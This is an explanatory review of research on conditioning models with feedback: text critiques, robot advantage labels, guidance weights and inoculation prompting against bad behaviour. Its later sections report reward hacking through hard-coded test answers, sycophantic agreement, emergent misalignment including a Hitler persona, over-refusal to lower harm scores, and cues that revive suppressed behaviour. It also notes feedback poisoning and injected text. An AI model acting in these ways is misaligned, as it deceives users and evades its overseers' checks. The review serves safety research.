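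For dialogue, GPT-3.5 graded each reply with one of four phrases, from "Harmless and very helpful" to "Harmful". After 20 rounds, the share of replies in the best category had risen by 49% and the share of harmful ones had fallen by half. ALT produced fewer harmful replies than a DPO model and was nearly as helpful. A version that expressed the same grades as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2", became less harmful partly by refusing or giving unrelated answers.

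### How much the words add

Unlike a good-or-bad label, a comment can describe several qualities at once. For example, the dialogue phrases distinguish a safe but useless reply from a safe and useful one. A single label would have to group the two together or treat one of them as harmful.

Luo and colleagues also expect a model to combine what it learns from separate comments. If one comment describes a program as correct but slow and another describes a program as fast but wrong, a model trained on both might produce a correct, fast program when asked for one. They compare this to an image generator that has seen bananas and surfers separately and can draw a surfing banana. The reported tests used positive comments from the training pool, so they don't show whether the model can follow a new combination. The equivalence doesn't show this either, because it covers only comments that occur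 in the data.

Longer comments can also make training worse. Abadal Lloret and colleagues let GPT-3.5 write free-form feedback on summaries instead of choosing a phrase. The resulting model beat the model it started from in 51% of comparisons, which is effectively no improvement, and beat a model trained with PPO in 33%. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary, and the researchers suspect this left no reliable signal to learn from. Luo and colleagues used a newer critic, gave it a reference answer to check against and prompted it to keep comments short. Any of these differences could explain why written feedback worked for them.

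*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing written feedback with a correct/incorrect label. The model answers, reads a critique and tries again, and is then trained to give the improved answer on its first attempt. Replacing the critique with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect" gave clearly worse results on logic puzzles and math. With full critiques, the model solved 80.2% of one set of logic puzzles, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO. On MATH500 the improvement was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%.

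The critic in this experiment had 235 billion parameters and the model it taught had 8 billion, so a critique could pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. GPT-5-nano's comments, which had to leave out where the mistake was, passed on very little. The result is therefore evidence that detailed critiques help a model revise an answer, but weaker evidence about whether general comments work as instructions.

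### A comment as a goal or as a correction

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) object that a feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as a goal to reach and doesn't use it to find the mistake in a failed response. In one of their examples, a program should list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on the answer is "Don't include n." A feedback-conditional policy trained on this program given that comment would learn to follow "Don't include n" with a program that includes n.

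Their alternative keeps the usual meaning of the comment. It compares the probability of each token in the response with and without the feedback f in the prompt:

signal for token t = log p(yₜ | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The signal is negative where the feedback makes the model less likely to repeat its own choice, in this case around the code that includes n. Training lowers the probability of those tokens when the prompt contains no feedback, so the developer doesn't need to add anything to the prompt at use time. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues didn't test a feedback-conditional policy, so we don't know how much worse it would do, if at all.

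*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied the same signal to users' follow-up messages in 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark tested. For example, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on hard prompts in math and coding. Users often ask for a correction in their follow-up messages, so these messages suit this method better than one that treats each message as a description of the preceding response.

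### Learning from wrong critiques

In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. This risk is most direct for a model trained to revise its answers. If every revision it trains on accepts the criticism, its training gives it no incentive to defend a correct answer against a mistaken user.

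In a feedback-conditional policy, a wrong critique has the same effect as a wrong label. Praise for a faulty proof, for example, teaches the model to write similar proofs when conditioned on positive feedback. Anyone who can submit feedback could deliberately train the model this way by praising harmful or incorrect responses.

The comment supplied at use time is another weak point. Luo and colleagues suggest letting users specify the feedback they want, which would be convenient for choosing a style. But users could then also ask for bad responses, as with safety instructions in ordinary language. A service that sets the comment itself should keep text from users or websites from appearing between the two feedback markers.

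## Robot control with positive and negative labels, and how to strengthen them at use time

One label for a whole attempt is too coarse for software agents, and even more so for a robot, which may work on one task for ten minutes and recover from several errors along the way. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, therefore trained Physical Intelligence's robot model on short stretches of movement, each labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In use, the model always gets the positive label. Practice with these labels more than doubled the number of shirts it folded and espressos it made per hour, although the experiments don't isolate the labels' contribution.

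### How a movement gets its label

The model receives a command such as "make me an espresso". It combines a language model that also processes camera images with a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements of two arms and their grippers.

People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues then train a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many time steps remain until success. The value V is minus that number, and situations that tend to end in failure get a very low value. The advantage of a movement compares the progress it made with the time it took, here 50 steps or about one second:

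A = −50 + V(after 50 steps) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps to finish, and 50 steps later it predicts 920. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = 30. If the robot instead fumbles the cup and the estimate rises to 1,010, the advantage is −60. A movement gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold.

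The value function scores each movement separately, so a useful movement in a failed attempt can still get a positive label. Separate scores also make it easier to combine the good parts of different attempts.

### The threshold, human corrections and missing labels

Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the data counted as positive during pretraining, which used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For data from the robot's own practice, they usually set the positive share at 40%. They lowered it to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because the robot already succeeded most of the time but worked slowly.

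A rarer positive label can raise a movement's probability further, by a factor of up to 2.5 when 40% of examples have the label and up to 10 when 10% do. However, a stricter threshold leaves fewer training examples with the label the model will be given in use.

In some practice attempts, a human operator took over when the robot was about to fail. Amin and colleagues labelled all the operator's corrections positive because they assumed that an expert's corrections are always good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trained humanoid robots for shop work, used the same rule.

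The assumption is doubtful when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator in motion-capture equipment took control of a humanoid with many-jointed hands. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled a hand back while they adjusted to the robot's pose. A baseline that imitated every correction did worse than the model it started from on both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. *ROVE* instead gives a penalty at the point where the operator has finished adjusting, and uses the value function to choose which movements get a positive label. Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. In a variant with a longer lookahead, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20.

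Amin and colleagues also left out the label on a random 30% of training examples. The model therefore learns the distribution of movements both with and without a label, and guidance can use the difference between the two.

### What practice with labels achieved

The table compares the final model with the version that learned each task from demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

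| Task | Time limit | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled |

The success rate reached about 90% or higher on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

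These gains combine the effects of the labels and of hundreds of new attempts per task. For espresso, the new data consisted of 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections. The nearest comparison without labels used weighted regression, which trains on the same data but gives more weight to movements with a higher advantage. On T-shirts and shorts, it reached a reasonable success rate but had far lower throughput than the method with labels. However, it started from a model pretrained without labels, so the two methods differed in more than the last stage of training. Amin and colleagues didn't report results for training on the same practice data with neither labels nor weighting.

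Labels can also remove a recurring mistake. The robot often folded one T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of practice in which only a centred, upward-facing collar counted as success, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment.

An outside test in simulation showed a smaller benefit. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) fine-tuned an earlier Physical Intelligence model on its own attempts. Average success was 75.1% before this training, 74.8% after training on successful attempts only, and 77.2% with positive and negative labels. Some conditions changed much more than the average. With the camera moved, success rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, but with the objects rearranged it fell from 77.8% to 64.0%.

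### Wrong labels and ignored labels

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, looked for where the label loses its effect. They trained robots on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately fumbled and then recovered. Every demonstration ended in success. The table gives the success rate over 30 attempts at each task.

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
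| Clean demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| All demonstrations, no labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels from a value function, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels from progress within each stage, as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Labels from a direct classifier, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Labels from a direct classifier, in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The value function's labels depend on the difference between two uncertain predictions, so a small error near the threshold can flip a label. The direct classifier instead compares two images 50 frames apart and predicts whether the robot made more progress between them than it normally makes in 30 frames. It learned this from the order of images in clean demonstrations, without human ratings.

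For bowl stacking, the value function labeled 71.1% of the useful frames as positive, and the classifier labeled 79.2%. The rest of the useful frames became examples of what to avoid. The fixed threshold may explain these errors better than noise does. The test set counted only the 20 or 30 frames after each planned mistake as bad, so nearly all frames were useful, but the value-function version was set to label just 70% of movements as positive. Amin and colleagues' description of the threshold is ambiguous, because their main text puts the pretraining threshold at the 30th percentile, which would make 70% positive, while their appendix makes 30% positive.

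A correct label helps only if it affects the robot's movements. A label written as text reaches the action expert only through the language model. To measure a label's influence, Wang, Qiu and colleagues kept the image and the half-generated movement fixed, switched the label, and checked whether the predicted movement changed in a consistent way. Text labels had a weak effect. Feeding the label directly into every layer of the action expert had the strongest effect of the methods tested, and it raised success from 70.0% to 90.0% on the bowl task and from 40.0% to 56.7% on the key task. Each rate comes from 30 attempts, and the 95% intervals overlap on both tasks.

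Robot models can fail to follow ordinary commands in the same way. The researchers trained one model on three tasks. It succeeded in 0%, 26.7% and 0% of attempts when they named the task only in words, and in 73.3%, 80.0% and 50.0% when they also fed the task's category into every layer. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes a garment-folding robot that made the movements for one kind of garment while its input named another. Feeding the garment type into every layer visibly reduced the problem, though Larchenko ran no controlled test.

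A third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door, provides the comparison with good-only training. The results are from 50 attempts per method:

| Training | Success | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, no labels | 34% | 51.7 s |
| Labels from a value function, in every layer | 64% | 42.5 s |
| Frames the classifier called good, no labels | 76% | 50.5 s |
| Labels from the classifier, in every layer | 86% | 43.2 s |

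Removing the bad frames, 5.7% of the total, raised the success rate by 42 percentage points. Keeping them with a negative label added another 10 points (five more successful attempts) and made the robot faster. Label quality mattered more than the choice between filtering and labelling, since filtering with the classifier worked better than labelling with the value function.

### Guidance: exaggerating the effect of the label

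If a label has too little effect, guidance can strengthen it at use time without further training. It starts from the model's distribution without a label and exaggerates the change that the good label makes:

p_w(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · [p(y | x, good) / p(y | x)]^w

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all responses. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(good | x, y) / p(good | x). The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out:

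p_w(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · p(good | x, y)^w

Setting w = 0 gives the distribution without a label, and w = 1 gives the same result as simply forcing the good instruction. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) proved in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that this kind of reweighting never lowers the expected reward in control tasks if the judgements of each action are accurate and the model samples exactly from the reweighted distribution.

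In the four-answer example from the first section, the chances of a good rating are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. At w = 3, answer C gets a score of 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.1458. The four scores add up to 0.2566, so the probability of C is 0.568.

| Weight w | A | B | C | D | Expected chance of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.326 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.70 |
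| 3 | 0.002 | 0.146 | 0.568 | 0.284 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.665 | 0.332 | 0.90 |

Written feedback took two online rounds after the offline stage to reach 0.84. Guidance reaches the same distribution by running the trained model twice for each response, once with the label and once without it. Guidance also amplifies the rater's mistakes. If the rater approves the wrong answer A with probability 0.8, expected quality at w = 3 is only 0.51.

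Robot models of this kind generate a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in several steps. At each step the network predicts a direction of adjustment, v, which plays the part of a gradient of the log-probability. Taking logarithms turns the product in the formula into a sum, so guidance becomes

v = v_unlabelled + w · (v_positive − v_unlabelled)

*ROVE* contrasts the positive label with the negative one instead:

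v = v_negative + w · (v_positive − v_negative)

In terms of probabilities, and writing g for p(good | x, y), this gives

p_w(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · g^w · (1 − g)^(1 − w)

At w = 1 the two versions agree. Above that, contrasting with the negative label has a stronger effect. In the four-answer example, it raises the expected chance to 0.88 at w = 2 and 0.90 at w = 3, compared with 0.80 and 0.84 for the other version. It also needs no unlabelled training examples. However, its formula divides by a power of 1 − g, which is close to zero for a response that almost never gets a bad label. A small error in the model's estimate can then change the result greatly.

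### A stricter threshold or a larger weight

Amin and colleagues prefer raising the threshold for a positive label to using strong guidance. In their experience, strong guidance pushes movements towards the edge of what the model has learned, which can make the robot overly aggressive. Guiding the adjustment steps also has no effect on the model's token outputs. They use a guidance weight of w = 1 by default and 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helps. However, changing the threshold requires retraining the model, whereas a developer can try many weights on one trained model.

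In theory, guidance shouldn't affect their model. A threshold turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label, so when the advantage is known, g is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. Frans and colleagues noticed this about their own threshold but still found that larger weights improved performance up to a point, after which it broke down.

This could be because the label has too little effect on the model's output. Suppose the model's learned ratio between labelled and unlabelled probabilities is only the fourth root of the correct ratio. A guidance weight of 4 then restores the correct ratio, so guidance corrects the label's effect instead of exaggerating it.

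This might also help explain why Larchenko needed much larger weights. The folding robot won the simulation round of a competition against 61 other teams, with 79.63% success and weights of 7 to 9. Larchenko first searched between 0 and 2, then kept raising the range because the highest value always did best. The training had no negative label, so the unlabelled examples included good movements as well as all the bad ones. It also showed the model good movements more often. Both choices make the labelled and unlabelled predictions more alike, so the difference between them needs a larger multiplier. A weight that works for one robot may therefore be far too strong for another that was trained differently.

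### What carries over to text

The guidance formula applies to a language model if the developer uses it on each next token:

log p_w(token) = (1 − w) · log p(token | text) + w · log p(token | text, good) + constant

Because the probabilities are normalized at each token, the result isn't exactly the guided distribution over whole responses. Large weights are risky here too, but instead of aggressive arm movements, they can produce strange tokens. Suppose a strange token has a probability of 0.0001 without the instruction and 0.001 with it, while a sensible token has 0.5 in both cases. At w = 5, the strange token becomes 20 times as likely as the sensible one. Probability estimates for such rare tokens are often poor, so a developer would have to exclude these tokens or keep the weight low.

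Labelling individual steps should also work for text, but the robot's measure of progress doesn't transfer. Finishing sooner is usually better when folding a shirt, but rewarding a language model for it would favour short answers. The value of a partial math solution could instead be the chance that it leads to the right answer. A program can estimate this by having the model complete the solution many times, though that takes a lot of compute for long responses.

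Developers can also check whether a language model neglects the instruction by giving it the same partial response under both instructions and seeing how much its predictions differ. Feeding the label into every layer of the action expert is a remedy more specific to robots, where a separate network produces the movements. A language model reads the instruction and writes the response with the same network, and Si and colleagues' safety tokens reliably switched a model's behaviour from the system prompt.

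The large gains over training without labels probably depend on the robot data. Robots trained without labels copied the operators' fumbles, and each fumble could spoil the attempt. In the math experiments, much of each failed attempt was worth copying, so there was less for the instruction to improve.

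## Training under the bad instruction and leaving it out at use time

Inoculation prompting needs no instruction at use time, unlike the robots, which needed their positive label every time they ran. The developer trains the model on bad responses with an instruction that asks for them, then runs it on ordinary prompts. Two research groups published the idea in October 2025 and agreed on a shared name. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, focused on cheating in code and similar faults. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly. Both groups found much less bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, but later experiments showed that prompts resembling the training instruction can bring it back.

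### Only the bad side has an instruction

The loss of conditional fine-tuning has one sum for good examples and another for bad ones. In its simplest form, inoculation prompting keeps only the sum for bad examples:

loss = − Σ log p(y | x, bad)

No term trains the model on the prompt x alone, which is what users will send, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the model will respond to it. The response depends on what carries over, through the shared parameters, from training with the instruction. The training data usually teaches a useful skill along with the bad habit, and the developer wants the skill to carry over and the habit to appear only with the instruction.

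Si and colleagues' safety tokens and the warning token used in pretraining also linked unsafe text to a marker, but both methods trained the model on plenty of safe text as well.

Inoculation doesn't require a label for each response. If a data set has a known fault, the developer can put the same request for that fault in front of every example, even those without it. Wichers and colleagues tried this on clean data and found no significant loss of performance on their tasks, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. But the developer has to know the fault in advance and be able to describe it.

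### Code that passes only the given test

Wichers and colleagues' main experiment used Python problems, each with one test. They rewrote every training solution to always return the test's expected value. If the test checks that the largest number in a short list is 9, the solution returns 9 for any list. They fine-tuned the 7B base version of Qwen 2 on these solutions, with an instruction to write code that works only on the given test. Then they removed the instruction and checked the model's new solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

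Inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than models trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, although the training data contained no honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write proper Python. When half of the training solutions were correct, models trained with any of the four prompts did better than the model before training.

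Four control instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on C# code, worked much worse than the inoculation prompts, so a difference between training and test prompts alone can't explain most of the effect. All four inoculation prompts also beat ordinary training on the cheating solutions followed by a safety instruction at use time, such as a request for a general solution.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the task with three newer models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained without inoculation hard-coded the answer to between 87% and 99% of new problems, compared with 5% to 6% for those trained with it. However, the paper used a variant of inoculation that also mixes in correct solutions, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

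Wichers and colleagues ran three more experiments:

- A model predicted ratings for restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others low ones, but the test reversed this pattern.
- A model checked users' solutions to problems about greatest common divisors. The users were always right in training, so the model learned to agree with them.
- A model learned to write persuasive replies on Reddit from examples that were also hostile.

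In the review task, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, while a safety instruction at use time made little difference by itself. After inoculation, adding a safety instruction that reviews in any category could have any rating slightly improved the results for most training instructions. In the divisor task, the best of seven safety instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

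The instruction's effect on the divisor task also depended on its wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left agreement with wrong answers in place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user on a rebuilt version of the task, so a drop in false agreement doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned to give the right answer.

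### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

A model fine-tuned on code with security flaws may start giving harmful advice or praising Nazis in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, cite a misalignment rate of 20% for GPT-4o after such training, rising to 65% when the prompt resembles a coding task.

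Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When they left the prompt out after training, the model very rarely gave misaligned answers. Training on examples of cheating on evaluations, or even on harmless statements of odd taste such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made the model misbehave, and the same prompt worked in those cases too.

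The inoculated models still wrote insecure code by default. Tan and colleagues treated this as a success because they wanted to keep the narrow behaviour and only stop it from spreading. The prompt about malice would have targeted the wrong behaviour for a developer who wants secure code.

Their controls again suggest that the instruction's meaning matters. A prompt that described subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a similar prompt that only said users often ask for code did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger string. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and that prompts that asked for the bad trait did better than placebo prompts.

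The method has been less successful on more realistic data. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested inoculation prompts on its author's set of realistic cheating examples, which had caused deeper misalignment than the usual ones. None of the prompts cleanly reduced the misalignment.

### Why stronger requests contain a behaviour better

Training changes a model more when the target response is unlikely. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, a cheating solution has a low loss, so training on it changes the model little. If the instruction doesn't make the model cheat, training has to make cheating more likely, and much of that change can carry over to ordinary prompts.

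Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula for how much training changes a behaviour when the instruction is absent:

change = k · (rate in the training data − rate the instruction elicits before training)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose every training solution cheats, the untrained model cheats 5% of the time on ordinary prompts, and k is 0.9:

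| Instruction in training | Cheating it elicits before training | Predicted cheating without it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5% | 90.5% |
| Weak request | 40% | 59% |
| Strong request | 90% | 14% |

If an instruction elicits more of the behaviour than the data contains, the formula predicts that training will make the behaviour rarer than it was at the start. A project member makes a similar point in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the work. The original theory was that the method worked because the instruction made cheating a way of following instructions. The commenter now thinks it works because the instructions elicit worse conduct than the examples contain, so fitting the examples does not require reinforcing cheating.

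The same formula applies to the skill the developer wants to keep. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini learned from replies that were both playful and brief, and inoculating against brevity preserved almost all the playfulness. When the replies were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the instruction to be playful had elicited both traits. In 32 such comparisons, k was usually close to 1.

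Wichers and colleagues tested this link by measuring how strongly each instruction elicited the bad behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for hostile replies, and 0.57 both for the divisor task and for code with a Mixtral model. A developer can therefore screen candidate instructions without training on each one. But these figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, which elicit little of the bad behaviour and do little to prevent the model from learning it, so they may overstate how well the test ranks the serious candidates. In the divisor task, three instructions elicited a lot of agreement but worked poorly as inoculations.

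With the Qwen 2 base model, no inoculation prompt elicited any cheating, yet some of the prompts worked well. In a summary of the project, Wichers and colleagues attributed the lack of cheating to the base model's poor instruction following. That explains why the screening test failed, but it doesn't explain why some of the prompts worked.

Tan and colleagues found support for the theory by teaching a Qwen model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then training it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first lesson about Alice, the same German training made the model answer in German as Bob too. The prompt therefore kept German from spreading to Bob only when the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice.

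This also explains why meaning matters more here than in the calculator experiments, where random strings worked as well as real words. Those models trained on both correct and incorrect attempts, so they could learn a meaning for any pair of strings. But an inoculation prompt has to work from the start of training, before the bad behaviour spreads.

A chatbot with safety training may refuse to follow the bad instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the original model rejected harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor", elicited more of this behavior.

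### What any fixed prompt does, and what clean examples add

Unrelated instructions had a much smaller effect in the controls, though not always zero. A model can tie what it learns to any fixed prompt used in training, and then show less of it when the prompt is gone. Research from early 2026, which both Dubiński and colleagues and Africa and Holmes discuss, attributes part of the benefit of inoculation to this mechanism.

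Leaving the instruction out at use time can also remove the wanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to respond in Spanish. At use time they wanted English in capital letters. They got it in 75% of answers when the prompt asked for concise replies, but in only 35% when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The instruction kept the Spanish from carrying over, but sometimes the capitals didn't carry over either.

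*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) deals with this through *stratified inoculation*, which adds clean examples that show only the wanted behaviour. About a quarter of these have neutral prompts, another quarter have unrelated statements, and the rest have prompts that negate the inoculation prompt, using either a fixed template or a paraphrase. For example, if bad examples follow "You write every response in ALL CAPS", some clean ones follow a statement that the model doesn't do this.

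Like the good half of conditional fine-tuning, the clean examples train the model on good responses, but they use many different prompts instead of a single good instruction. They teach the model directly to behave well by default, even when a prompt resembles the bad instruction. In Africa and Holmes's tests on reckless advice about extreme sports, this variant leaked less bad behaviour and kept more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation or inoculation with varied wording. Unlike plain inoculation, it requires clean examples.

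### Similar prompts bring the behaviour back

If the model has tied a behaviour to an instruction, the instruction should still produce that behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made only two of their six models more willing to misbehave on request. In the other four, it made no clear difference or reduced compliance.

Tan and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers when the system prompt only described the code it writes. They quote this prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another, so the wording is uncertain. Neither version mentions malice or resembles the training sentence about an evil assistant. The prompt probably triggers the behavior because the model associates it with the training data, in which every example was a coding task.

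Dubiński and colleagues searched systematically for such prompts. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and tested them under various system prompts, including that one. Up to 31% of answers were misaligned. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back some misalignment, although it had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

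Their most extreme case mixed 90 innocuous facts from Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The answers giving those facts had a distinctive format. When a test question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without a system prompt, seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers, and one showed no benefit.

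The nine successful models gave the name almost every time when they were given the training prompt again, far more often than models trained without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it 0% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, worked much better. It suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

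A prompt that means the opposite of the training instruction can still revive the trained behaviour, possibly because it puts the model in a similar internal state. In tests on two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a behaviour produced internal activity close to that of the training context. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar state causes the behaviour.

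The source of the bad responses also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, under a prompt that asked for them. The training prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt. With the self-written answers, similar or opposite prompts had no effect. The elicitation theory predicts this advantage, since a model's own responses to an instruction are already likely under it. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

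DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers under the training prompt when its training data included the written reasoning behind each false answer. The rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave the model another harmless explanation for the falsehood.

### An instruction that users can't type

Ordinary users can type an English inoculation prompt, or something close to it, which could cue the bad behaviour. A special token seems safer, although the text around it can also become a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a quarantine token marked the bad behaviour. The inoculation prompts placed this token in phrases about the model's environment. Under the default test prompt, measured misalignment was 0.21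 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. A quarantine cue in the prompt raised these figures to 0.51 and 0.37, and sandbox and simulation cues raised them less. In a separate test, replacing the token with English synonyms also often brought out misaligned answers, though the effect varied widely in strength.

Africa and Holmes's method, from November 2026, uses a newly coined word with no English around it:

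1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. The rest of the model stays fixed.
2. Fine-tune the model on bad examples with this token as the whole system prompt, and on clean examples with other prompts.
3. Delete the token's numbers before releasing the model, so that no typed text can produce it.

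On extreme sports advice, typing the English request made 32% of a Qwen model's answers misaligned after stratified inoculation in English, and 0.1% after inoculation with the new token. For code, the results varied between models. The table shows how often each model hard-coded its solutions when someone typed the English request for cheating or a close variant:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Inoculated in English | Inoculated with the new token |
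|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.5% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| OLMo | 40.1% | 80.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemma | 96.9% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

After fine-tuning with English inoculation, Qwen and OLMo cheated on request much more often than before, though less often than models trained without inoculation, which did so at least 94% of the time. Using the new token instead removed this increase. Gemma almost always cheated on request even before fine-tuning, so there was little increase for inoculation to prevent.

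Using a token that users can't type doesn't by itself stop typed text from bringing back the bad advice. In one control, the researchers gave the new token the same numbers as the word "thing" and didn't train it on the paired answers. Typing "thing" then brought the bad advice back on Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did. When the numbers were chosen randomly, typing the letter "z" brought it back on Qwen. Training the token on the paired answers, and then fine-tuning the model with it, moved the token away from anything that typed text could imitate.

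The bad behaviour is still in the model, and it returned when Africa and Holmes restored the token's numbers. An attacker with the model's parameters could also use a program to search for prompts that brought much of it back on Gemma and some of it on OLMo, though not on Qwen. Africa and Holmes see the ability to restore behaviour as an advantage when a developer wants to keep some knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, for trusted users.

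Another method, GRAFT, routes what the model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before release. It usually leaked less bad behaviour than the new token, but it also removed more of what the developer wanted to keep. In the sports test, where the developer wanted answers to include historical background, Gemma included it in 13% of answers after GRAFT and 89% after inoculation with the token.

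The new token did little to reduce bad behaviour that appeared without any cue. In the divisor task, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with the English instruction and 27.4% with the new token. The token also failed to limit hostile replies when users asked for them.

### Reinforcement learning and Anthropic's own training

The experiments above used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a flawed reward can teach a model to cheat. Inoculation then means telling the model, while it generates its attempts, that cheating is acceptable.

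Anthropic tried this in a realistic version of its own training process. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company reported in 2025 that inoculation led to a 75% to 90% reduction in the broader misalignment caused by cheating, measured on ordinary prompts without the inoculation prompt. Anthropic also tried rewriting the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuning on the result, but misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues think using the inoculation prompt during the attempts worked better partly because the model learned from its own responses and wrote out its reasoning, both of which had helped in their experiments.

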